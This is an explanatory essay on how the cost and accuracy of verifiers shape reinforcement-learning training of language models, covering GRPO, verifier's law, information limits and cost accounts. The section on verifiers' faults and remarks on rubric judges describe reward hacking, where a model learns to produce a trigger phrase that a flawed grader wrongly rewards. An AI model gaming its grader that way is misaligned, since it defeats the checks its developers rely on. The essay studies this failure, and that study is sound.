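# How the Cost of Verifying Outputs Determines Which Tasks AI Systems Can Be Trained On

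## How models learn from scored attempts, and the claim about verification cost

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming by large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, came from RL. Scoring an attempt can take money, computing power, an expert's time or a long wait. Checking a sum takes almost none of these, while testing a new medicine takes years of trials. Several well-known researchers think this difference largely determines which kinds of work AI systems become good at.

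Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining, in which a developer trains a network to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text and code. Pretraining gives the network broad knowledge and a tendency to continue text much as people would. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what this simple process produces.

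In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner contrasts RL with pretraining, which she classes as a kind of imitation. In RL, she explains, the model has to find its own way to solve a problem, and training then reinforces whatever worked. RL is an old idea, and in the 2010s it produced programs that matched or beat people at Atari games, Go and Dota 2. It took longer to become routine for language models. Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, dates that change to 2025, when RL on automatically checkable tasks became the standard new stage of training.

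### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants to improve a model's mental arithmetic and asks it to compute 17 × 24. The model makes eight separate attempts. It picks its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ. One splits the product into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, and another makes a carrying error. Each attempt, from the question to the final answer, is a *rollout*, and the eight together are a *group*.

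A *verifier* then scores every rollout. It can be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, another model, a person or a physical experiment. Here it is a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the stored answer, 408. If three rollouts end in 408 and five do not, the three get a *reward* of 1 and the five get a reward of 0.

What matters next is how each rollout did compared with its group. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so a right answer lies 0.625 above it and a wrong one 0.375 below. The usual formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

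advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is about 0.52, which gives each right attempt an advantage of +1.21 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.72. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make every word of the three right attempts slightly more likely and every word of the five wrong ones slightly less likely. It limits how much a single round can change the model, then moves on to the next question.

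This recipe is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method needed a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the score an attempt should be expected to get. Using the group average instead saves memory and computing power but requires several scored attempts on every question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) used eight when it ran the method as a baseline.

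A verifier that checks only the final answer gives every word in a rollout the same verdict, so a rollout that blundered twice and landed on 408 by luck earns the same +1.21 as a clean one. If every rollout in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a model that succeeds with probability p, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the chance of such a wasted group of G rollouts as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that chance is under 1% if the model succeeds half the time and 92% if it succeeds one time in a hundred. The developer still pays for all eight verdicts when the group is wasted. More rollouts can make a hard task usable for training. In the same work, the model made 16 attempts at each of 112 tasks it had failed in all four preliminary trials, and 70 of those tasks then produced a mix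 of successes and failures.

A full training run needs a great many scores. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a run with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. During the run, the model's average score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The verifiers were simple programs that matched final answers or ran code against test cases. If experts had scored the attempts instead, at ten dollars each, scoring alone would have cost $53 million. Toner points out that with human graders, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to read. Toner adds that money is the lesser problem for a rich company, since grading also takes time and harder tasks need more specialized graders.

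### Verifier's law

Many tasks take far less work to check than to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei described this gap, the asymmetry of verification, as one of the most important ideas in the field. His simplest example is sudoku. Solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against interlocking constraints, while checking a filled grid means reading each row, column and box once. The training environments in *RLVE* (2025) use such a checker. It needs no stored solution, which helps because a puzzle may have several.

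Other tasks take about as much work to check as to solve. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the answer is to do the sum again. Some tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a second, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports a similar divide in tests where language models checked solutions. Checking brought larger gains on tasks such as Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that is also hard to solve but quick to check, while multiplying two matrices offers no such shortcut.

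People can also widen the gap by doing work in advance. A solution to a competition problem is laborious to check from scratch but trivial to check against an answer key, and a good set of test cases makes a program similarly easy to check. Someone has to prepare the key, but only once. In DeepSeek's run, each stored answer was used to check about 26 attempts on average.

Asymmetry is a ratio, though, so it doesn't measure the total resources needed to check an output. Adding two 900-digit numbers has no asymmetry, because checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it, but a computer can do either in a tiny fraction of a second. The quantity that matters for a training budget is *verification cost*, which is the money, computing power, expert time and delay involved in scoring one output.

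From the asymmetry Wei draws what he calls verifier's law. It holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: the verifier can check many solutions at the same time.
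4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: scores can rank many solutions to one problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Most benchmarks fail the last of these conditions, but Wei does not think it matters much, since the average of many right-or-wrong scores is continuous. He attributes the law to speed of iteration. When a task meets the conditions, a developer can make many adjustments to the model, and each carries a lot of information. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches much the same view by asking what a model can practise. The environment must allow a fresh start, many attempts and an automatic reward. He expects work that doesn't meet these requirements, such as creative or strategic work, to lag, and to improve only through imitation or lucky generalization.

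The law makes two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. The first is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in proportion. Evidence against this would be developers finding some hard-to-check kind of work as easy to train as an easy-to-check one, for instance because skill carried over from other tasks. Strict proportionality is hard to test, since Wei gives no unit for ease and no weights for the five conditions, but the general trend is testable. The second claim is a forecast that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. This could come true even if models also became excellent at tasks that nobody can check easily, in which case ease of verification would have had very little effect on what AI could be trained to do. The forecast is also hard to refute, because any problem that AI fails to solve might turn out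 to be impossible. Elsewhere in the essay, Wei narrows it to problems that meet all five conditions and to "the next few years".

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This supports his forecast, but it is weak evidence that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. As Wei notes, a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the record contains many checkable tasks that AI has mastered and hardly any uncheckable ones for comparison.

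His best example, AlphaEvolve, adds a further complication. It is a Google system that improves solutions to a single problem by repeatedly guessing and checking, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A verifier that is easy to run helps while the system is working on the problem, whether or not it also helped in training. Toner describes the same use of extra computing power, which is letting a finished model try a problem many times, grading the attempts automatically and keeping the best. So when an AI system does well on checkable work, the reason may be better training or the ability to check and retry as it went.

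In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a later version of the essay, Wei calls his claim the "verifier's rule" and distinguishes it from the P = NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. He does not predict how long solving will take. He also extends the rule beyond computing, to finding the best catalyst for a reaction or the fastest car body, provided that people build systems to measure those things quickly and at scale. The rule depends heavily on that condition, and for a great deal of valuable work nobody has such systems.

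### Easy to verify, expensive to verify

Toner warns against confusing "easy to verify" with "has a definite answer". Whether a reaction pathway yields a particular substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes laboratory work. A poem written to fit set constraints has no single right version, but anyone can check whether it meets them. Toner calls the chemistry question hard to verify. "Easy but expensive" is more exact, because the result leaves little room for dispute and the only difficulty is the cost of getting it.

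AI research has a purer case. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures. The loss is a single number that measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case a fixed sample from OpenAI's own code. Lower is better. Now imagine training a model to invent better methods of pretraining. To score one proposal properly, someone has to pretrain a large model with it and read off the loss. On Wei's list the task does well for objective truth, low noise and continuous reward, and fails on speed and scale. A single group of eight rollouts would take eight large training runs and would pay for one small adjustment. (One could count those runs as part of the attempt instead of part of the check. The bill is the same, and it arrives before the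 reward does.)

The natural solution is a *proxy verifier*, a cheap check that stands in for the expensive one. Here, that might be the loss of a much smaller model. Whether the proxy works depends on its accuracy, which is separate from its cost. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a verifier: its verdicts must track the truth, it must cost far less than producing a candidate, and a model trained against it must not be able to learn to collect rewards for false answers. A cheap, mostly accurate verifier can still be vulnerable to this last failure, which is a form of reward hacking.

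Even simple answer-matching produces errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits the programs that grade mathematical answers and reports that rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers because they are too rigid about format, while model-based judges tend to accept wrong ones because of reward hacking. For example, a rule-based checker that expects "408" may reject "four hundred and eight".

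In robotics, where checking is physical, *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compared roughly 150 verifiers on two scales. Availability combines how much a verdict costs, how early in the attempt it comes and how often one can ask for it. Credibility is how much one can infer about the task from a high score. Across human judges, written rules, trained models and signals from inside the robot's own model, credibility fell as availability rose. This pattern comes from existing designs in one field. There is no proof that it must hold in others, and arithmetic is a clear exception. But it suggests that making an expensive check cheaper will often make it less accurate.

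Delay should also be recorded separately from cost. Checking a forecast of next year's prices costs almost nothing, but the forecaster has to wait a year to do it. A panel of specialists may answer within an hour but charge a lot.

| Task and verifier | Cost of one score | Wait | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, against a stored answer | Almost nothing | Under a second | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
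| A program, against test cases | A little computing power | Seconds to minutes | The tests miss a fault |
| A forecast of next year's prices, against the outcome | Almost nothing | A year | A poor forecaster gets lucky |
| A pretraining method, by the loss of a large model | A large training run | The length of the run | A gain on one sample of text may not hold on another |
| A diet, by a trial on people | A large trial | Years | The groups differ in other ways |

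### Three questions

The broadest question is whether verification cost determines what developers can train. If it does, AI skill at a task should correlate closely with low verification cost, and the cost of verifying a type of work should fall before AI performance on it improves. If it does not, developers must have ways to train on work that is costly to verify, such as using good enough proxies or paying for a small number of expensive scores.

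*Deployment scale* means the words, computing power, running time and outside resources that a system uses for one task in practice. DeepSeek's run allowed up to about 65,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per attempt, and it needed millions of attempts. An agent that works for days on a large software project, or runs its own experiments, may use far more on a single task. It is unclear whether anyone has the resources to run RL on whole tasks of that size, in groups, thousands of times over.

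If not, much depends on *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those in training. A model that learned on small, cheap tasks might carry the skill over to large, expensive ones, or from mathematics to law. Toner guessed that developers would find automatic grading for only a small share of the work people want done, and that training there would generalize well enough for modest hand-made datasets to cover much of the rest. The cost of checking large tasks would be a lesser obstacle if transfer were good, but close to decisive if it were poor.

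These questions require several kinds of evidence. Theory can set an upper limit on how much a model could learn from one score, but only under assumptions simpler than any real training run. Cost accounts show what scores cost, but prices change, and a high price does not prove that nobody will pay it. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers train the same model once with a good verifier and once with a bad one, or train it on short tasks and test it on long ones. These experiments are usually run at a fraction of commercial scale.

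Frontier systems, the most capable models of the day, show what happens at full scale, but companies seldom publish what they trained them on. Toner faced this problem with Deep Research, OpenAI's web-research agent. OpenAI said it had used RL on browsing tasks, but she could not tell whether the company had learned to grade browsing automatically in bulk or whether a model already trained in mathematics and code had needed only a little more training. Field studies of AI in the workplace bear on training only indirectly, but they record how much time and effort checking takes when the verifier is an employee with other things to do.

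## Theory: how much a model can learn from each score

A developer who trains a model on a task pays for the attempts, for the checks and for the task itself. If the model makes N rollouts each time it meets the task, then

cost per task = N × (cost of a rollout + cost of a check) + cost of building the task ÷ number of uses

The cost of a rollout is mostly computing power, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reading a long passage costs far less than writing one, because memory speed limits how fast a model can write. Any servers the agent rents or simulations it runs during the rollout add to this cost. The cost of a check is the verification cost. The cost of building a task covers the question, the answer key or tests, and any software the model has to work in. The developer spreads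 this cost over every round that uses the task.

Suppose an expert charges $400 to write a programming problem with its tests, and the developer uses it in 20 rounds of 16 rollouts, so the building cost is $20 per round. If a rollout costs $0.50 and running the tests on it costs $0.01, each round costs about $28. If an expert instead reads every program for $25, each round costs $428. The developer pays for N checks in every round but pays to build the problem only once, so reuse lowers only the building cost per round. Reuse stops helping once the model solves the problem every time, because every group then gets uniform scores and the developer needs a new problem.

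The formula gives the price of a set of scores. Most of the theory is about how much a model can learn from those scores, which the formula doesn't cover.

### At most one bit per verdict

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord measures how much information a model can learn from each score in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

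Pretraining tests the model on every token it has to predict. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each correct token could provide about 16 bits of information to a model that had no idea what was coming. After some training, the model can guess much of the text, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

In RL with a pass-or-fail verifier, the model receives at most 1 bit of information after writing a whole rollout. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable rollout length for early reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining. For agents working on tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. A system judged only after a month of work on a project would receive at most one bit for that month.

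One bit is also the best case. A verdict tells the model less when the outcome was predictable. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which reaches 1 bit only at p = 50%.

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | Groups of 64 with uniform scores | Average rollouts until the scores differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | Almost none | 3 |
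| 10% | 0.47 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 53% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 94% | 1,000 |

At a 1% pass rate, more than half of all groups of 64 are wasted. The last column uses a formula from *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Li, Chen and colleagues also calculate that a developer would need 229 rollouts at that pass rate for a 90% chance of a usable group. If each rollout costs $1 and each check costs $10, getting at least one pass and one failure costs an average of $33 at a 50% pass rate and $1,100 at 1%.

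Each score also provides less information as the pass rate approaches 100%. A 99% pass rate yields 0.08 bits, the same as a 1% pass rate, and Ord notes that this could make it slow to train a fairly reliable model to reach the 99%-plus reliability that many practical uses require.

When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with groups of eight rollouts, more than 40% of the rollouts contributed nothing to training. Early in the run, the share of groups in which every rollout failed peaked near 95%. They then moved rollouts from easy problems to hard ones, giving some problems as many as 93, and raised average scores on mathematics tests by two to four points. They estimate that equal groups would have needed about twice the computing power to achieve the same gain. The method suits mathematics because 93 rollouts need 93 checks, and checking an answer against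 an answer key takes almost no computation.

### Why so few bits can teach so much

Ord notes that his figures are ceilings and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He adds that some bits matter more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining data, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board, is of little use. Partial credit can raise the ceiling. A score that counts how many of ten tests a program passes has eleven possible values and can carry up to about 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that a score would give the model more than a few useful bits, even if it were very finely graded.

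The caveat about relevance weakens the argument most. DeepSeek's run of 5.3 million scored attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, a model would get the same amount from 1.8 million tokens of pretraining text, perhaps fifteen novels. Nobody would expect training on fifteen novels to improve a model's mathematics as much as that run did.

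In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze the roughly 7.6 billion parameters, or internal numbers, of a Qwen2.5 model and trained only 13 new ones, which together take up 26 bytes. RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83%. They argue that a worked solution contains a lot of information, but the model cannot tell which parts matter, whereas a reward is a tiny signal that depends only on success. Over many fresh attempts, the features that lead to success repeatedly occur with high scores, and everything else averages out.

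Their run produced at most 90,000 verdicts, from 7,500 problems with four attempts each in three passes. The 13 numbers could store only 208 bits of information from those verdicts. That is too little to hold much new mathematics, so RL most likely made the model use skills it already had. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would be consistent with this explanation. The information ceiling probably matters more when a task requires knowledge that the model lacks. Ord guesses that the shortage of information will make RL's effects narrow, improving the skills it targets and doing little for others.

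Ord later linked this argument to measured results in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). From OpenAI's published charts, he estimates that a gain that takes 100 times more computing power when the model is in use would take 10,000 times more in RL training, which he regards as consistent with RL's low information efficiency. However, the connection is loose. If RL always extracted 30,000 times less information per token, every gain would take 30,000 times more computing power, but the returns from each further doubling would stay the same. Those returns would worsen only if verdicts became steadily less informative as training went on, for example because rollouts kept getting longer. Epoch AI also objects, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that the data on RL scaling are thin.

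### Why length hurts

Suppose a task needs h steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

p × p × … × p = p^h

A model that is right 99% of the time on each step has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps correctly, a 37% chance of completing 100 and a 1% chance of completing 458.

Length therefore reduces learning in two ways. The model writes more tokens for each verdict, and beyond a certain length the verdict becomes predictable. For the model with 99% accuracy per step, a 69-step task has a pass rate of about 50% and yields 1 bit in total. A 458-step task is under seven times as long but yields only 0.08 bits in total, about 80 times less information per step. The cost of a check often rises with length as well, though this doesn't follow from the formula.

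The same exponent also magnifies improvements in accuracy per step. In a LessWrong discussion, *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, one participant gives the example of a task that needs 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raised its accuracy per step to 95%, it would succeed 36% of the time. But the model could hardly learn this from the 20-step task itself, because it would almost never succeed. It would have to learn the steps on shorter tasks. The h1 study, which chains short mathematics problems into long ones, includes a proof that lengthening tasks gradually needs exponentially fewer samples than starting at full length. The reply in the LessWrong thread is that these gains run out. If RL only makes reliable what the model could already do occasionally, progress on long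 tasks stops once the individual steps are reliable.

Real tasks seldom match the assumptions behind p^h. An agent that runs its program, sees an error message and repairs the fault can still finish the task after a wrong step. If the model with 99% accuracy per step catches and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Mistakes also cluster, because a model that misreads the assignment gets many later steps wrong. The formula explains well why long tasks are hard to learn from scratch, but it does not reliably predict any particular model's pass rate.

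Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, approach length from the other side and ask how long a developer should let each rollout run. The answer depends on a ratio they call the relative budget:

relative budget = token limit ÷ average number of tokens to the first correct solution

Suppose the starting model needs 8,000 tokens on average to solve a problem. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the relative budget (the limit divided by that average) is 0.25, and the model nearly always runs out of tokens before finishing. In this deficient regime, successes are so rare that the number of rollouts needed to guarantee an improvement rises sharply as the ratio approaches zero. In the balanced regime, around a ratio of 1, fast and slow attempts get clearly different rewards, and the model learns the most from each rollout.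 In the ample regime, far above 1, learning stays stable, but each round improves the model less and guaranteeing an improvement takes more rollouts.

Tests with small models on mathematics problems broadly agreed with the theory. The learning signal was negligible below a ratio of about 0.8. Accuracy after training rose steeply near 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. Wachi and colleagues put the best range at 1.5 to 2.0, or 12,000 to 16,000 tokens for the problem above. Their idealized formulas gave a lower optimum, between 1.0 and 1.4, and they attribute the difference to a long tail of slow solutions.

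If the result carries over to agents, it sets a minimum cost for each rollout. A developer whose model needs a million tokens to solve a task would have to allow about 1.5 to 2 million per attempt, and most attempts would fail if they were cut short to save money. However, going from school mathematics to agents is a big step, and the theory depends on a convenient reward. The reward is higher for earlier solutions, by roughly one point for each unused token, so two successful rollouts usually get different scores. An ordinary pass-or-fail verifier would give both a 1. With an ample budget, whole groups would then score the same and the model would learn nothing from them, so the fall-off above the best range should be worse than in the theory. The paper does not resolve the pass-or-fail case, and it assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes.

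### What an unreliable verifier costs

Now suppose the verifier does make mistakes. It accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong answer with probability f. Right attempts earn an average reward of a and wrong ones an average of f, and training can only act on the difference:

J = a − f

A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. One that accepts 60% of both has J = 0 and is useless.

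Errors shrink the signal by the factor J, but the randomness in the scores remains. Averaging over more rollouts reduces that randomness only by the square root of their number, so the developer needs roughly 1/J² times as many rollouts to restore the original signal-to-noise ratio. Similarly, an opinion poll needs four times as many respondents to detect a gap half as wide.

Two groups have proved versions of this for GRPO, the training recipe from *DeepSeekMath*. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that random errors multiply the average adjustment to the model by exactly J, in the variant of the method that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. In the standard method the factor is

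J × (standard deviation of true rewards ÷ standard deviation of noisy rewards)

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model each question as a competition between good and bad ways of answering and derive how fast training eliminates the bad ones. The speed is proportional to J, so the number of training steps is roughly proportional to 1/J. This is lower than 1/J² because their result applies to very large groups, in which the randomness averages out. With small groups, the developer also needs more scored answers to average it out.

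Suppose a rollout costs $1 and the developer can choose between a perfect check for $10 and a check for $0.10 with J = 0.7. Each rollout then costs $11 with the perfect check and $1.10 with the cheap one. Matching the signal from one perfectly scored rollout takes 1/0.7², or about 2.04, cheaply scored rollouts, which cost about $2.24 in total. The cheap check is therefore almost five times better value. At these prices, it would remain the better buy until J fell to about 0.32, as with a verifier that accepts 66% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones.

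This result depends heavily on rollouts being cheap.

| Cost of a rollout | With the perfect $10 check | With the $0.10 check, for equal signal |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10.10 | $0.41 |
| $1 | $11.00 | $2.24 |
| $10 | $20.00 | $20.61 |
| $100 | $110.00 | $204.29 |

An inaccurate verifier wastes rollouts, so using one to save money backfires once each rollout costs more than about $9.40. Cheap, inaccurate checking is better suited to short questions. Accuracy is worth much more on long agentic tasks, where one attempt may use a million tokens or more, but it is also harder to achieve.

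The 1/J² rule works well near a 50% pass rate but less well on hard tasks. At a 1% pass rate, a verifier that errs 15% of the time in each direction still has J = 0.7, but about 95% of the answers it accepts are wrong, because there are so many more wrong answers to accept. The standard-method factor is then 0.19 instead of 0.7, so matching the perfect check would take about 27 times as many rollouts and cost $30 instead of $11. If the same J came entirely from false rejections, with the verifier accepting 70% of right answers and no wrong ones, the cost would be only about $1.58. On hard problems, a developer should therefore much prefer a verifier that is too strict to one that is too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that false acceptances also did more damage than false rejections at equal J in code-training experiments.

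Rad and colleagues also conclude that if J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear and the model ends up as good as it would have with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, training makes it steadily worse. Verifier errors would therefore change how fast the model learns but not how good it eventually becomes, unless they pushed J to zero or below. An experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) fits this for moderate noise, with a peak test reward of about 0.90 when both error rates were 15% and 0.89 when both were 5%.

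El Mansouri and colleagues, by contrast, prove that random errors also lower the final accuracy, however long training lasts. The two proofs differ because theirs includes a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The model settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the reward, so the model settles closer to where it started. Extra rollouts can reduce the noise in the training signal but cannot remove this shortfall.

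A developer also has to measure J, which requires the expensive check. El Mansouri and colleagues give the number of trusted examples needed, which again grows as 1/J². For J = 0.7, estimating it to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 right answers and 1,800 wrong ones. At $10 each, these cost about $36,000, which should be counted as part of the cost of building the cheap check. The cheap check saves $8.76 per rollout in the $1 example, so it would recover the $36,000 after about 4,100 rollouts, a tiny fraction of a run like DeepSeek's.

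### When the model learns the verifier's faults

The calculation assumes that verifier errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. The error rates then stay fixed during training, because the model can do nothing to cause or avoid an error. Real verifiers often violate this assumption. A test suite misses the same fault every time, and a language model acting as judge may give higher scores to answers that contain a certain phrase.

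Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects all wrong answers except those containing a particular phrase, which it always accepts. At the start, only 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase, so J is 0.89 and the verifier looks excellent. But a wrong answer with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, while a right answer without it earns 0.9 on average. Training therefore reinforces the phrase, and the false-acceptance rate rises. J falls to zero when 90% of wrong answers contain the phrase, and beyond that point training favours wrong answers over right ones.

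Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults of this kind in a verifier for arithmetic. In one run the false-acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about the fiftieth step. If the model can add the phrase and still do the sum correctly, it soon earns full marks on everything, so scores within each group become identical and progress stops. If the rewarded habit conflicts with correct working, the model unlearns the correct method and its accuracy collapses. Consistent false rejections did much less harm, because the model could learn to avoid the format that triggered them.

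The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the result. Gupta and Joshi, summarizing these experiments, write that the damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. Rare triggers are easier to find when the model makes more attempts. In a run of 5.3 million attempts, a fault that the untrained model would set off once in 100,000 tries would come up about 50 times even without any encouragement from training. RL can then make outputs that the verifier rewards by mistake more common, just as it does with rare successes.

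Some consistent faults stay harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on real test suites that pass some wrong programs. Wrong programs did not become more common during that training, as the theory for positive J predicts. No theory yet lets a developer predict which kind of fault a verifier has. Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field, because there is no mathematical theory of errors that a model can learn to exploit comparable to the one for random errors.

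Without such a theory, the $2.24 price holds only while J stays at 0.7, so a developer has to keep checking J. Sending one rollout in twenty to the $10 check as well would add $0.50 per rollout and raise the price for equal signal to about $3.27, still far below $11. However, this audit can catch a fault in the cheaper check only after the model has started to exploit it.

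## Cost accounts: what it takes to check an output in different kinds of work

Building a verifier may mean writing an answer key, a set of tests or a marking scheme, or copying a whole website. Many rollouts can use the same verifier, so one that takes a lot of work to build can still suit a training method that needs thousands of scores. A verifier that takes up an expert's afternoon for each score is usually unsuitable for such a method, however little work it took to set up.

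The table covers eight kinds of check, including two OpenAI tests, HealthBench and GDPval. HealthBench tests medical answers. More than 260 physicians wrote its rubrics (lists of grading criteria), and a model applies them (Patel and Kourabi, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*). GDPval has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as filing a tax return for an invented person. Experts grade it by choosing between a model's work and a human professional's (Kourabi and Patel, 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science*). The Remote Labor Index makes a similar comparison for freelance projects.

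| Check | Built once | Used for every output | Money and time per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a final answer | A question and its answer | A few lines of code | No figure |
| Running unit tests | A task with its tests, usually $200 to $2,000 | A server to run the program | No figure |
| Checking a formal proof | A precise statement of what to prove | A proof-checking program | No figure |
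| Grading by rubric with a model | The rubric | A model that reads the answer and the rubric | About $0.03 for a 2,000-token judgment; no figure for time |
| Training and scoring a machine-learning model | Test data and a scoring program | A training run | No figure |
| Expert comparison (GDPval, Remote Labor Index) | The task and a professional's version of it, often several hours' work | An expert who studies both versions | No figure |
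| Laboratory experiment | A protocol and equipment | Materials, staff and instrument time | No figure |
| Clinical trial | A protocol and trial sites | Patients, staff and follow-up | Years; no figure for money |

"No figure" means that evidence on the cost is missing, not that checking is free. Without measured prices in the lower rows, we can roughly rank these kinds of work by cost, but we can't test Wei's idea that ease of training is proportional to verifiability.

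The three-cent figure for a model's judgment is calculated from the price of xAI's Grok 4 model. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) gives that price as $15 per million output tokens. At that rate, a judge that writes 2,000 tokens about an answer costs $0.03, plus a little for the tokens it reads. An expert who charged $60 an hour and took an hour to compare two pieces of work would cost 2,000 times as much. At three cents each, the 5.3 million scores in DeepSeek's run would cost about $159,000.

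### Paying once for many checks

With a rubric, the expert's work goes into writing the rubric rather than checking the outputs. Yunzhong He, a researcher at the data company Scale AI, compares this to marking a history exam in an interview in TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* ("Who sets, sells and marks the exams for large models?"). Students word their answers differently, so nobody can mark them by matching letters. But even a teaching assistant who isn't especially clever can mark them using a scheme the professor wrote in advance. In the same way, a weaker model can grade a stronger one.

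The saving depends on finding an expert who can write the knowledge down. According to the same interview, AI companies quickly collected most of the rubrics that were easy to get. The next ones presumably cost more, or cover judgments that experts find harder to put into words. Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, who took part, thought that rubrics for experts' subjective judgments still needed a lot of work.

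An agent's answer can be easier to check on simulated software than on a live site. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Prices on a live booking site keep changing, so checking the answer means repeating the search. The builder of a simulated copy chose every listing and knows which is cheapest, so a program can check the answer at once.

Kourabi and Patel put the price of such copies at about $20,000 per website and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Copies of complex products cost more. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at task-building start-ups and AI laboratories. One of them mentioned figures around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like the workplace messaging program Slack.

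One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If it supports 300, and the developer makes 64 rollouts on each task in each of five training runs, the copy is used for 96,000 rollouts. The $300,000 then comes to $3.13 per rollout, and comparing the answer with the stored one adds almost nothing. If the developer used the copy for a single task in a single run, it would cost $4,688 per rollout. Some of this money pays for the environment the agent works in rather than for the check, but the two are hard to separate because the check is cheap only if the builder controls what is in the simulated site.

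Sometimes a check can be built from work that other people have already done. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, starts from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Kourabi and Patel describe its automated pipeline, which keeps only changes that programmers accepted and that came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and the pipeline runs the tests before and after the change. At least one test must fail before the change, and every test that failed must pass afterwards. About one change in 21 passes this filtering, which leaves 21,336 tasks.

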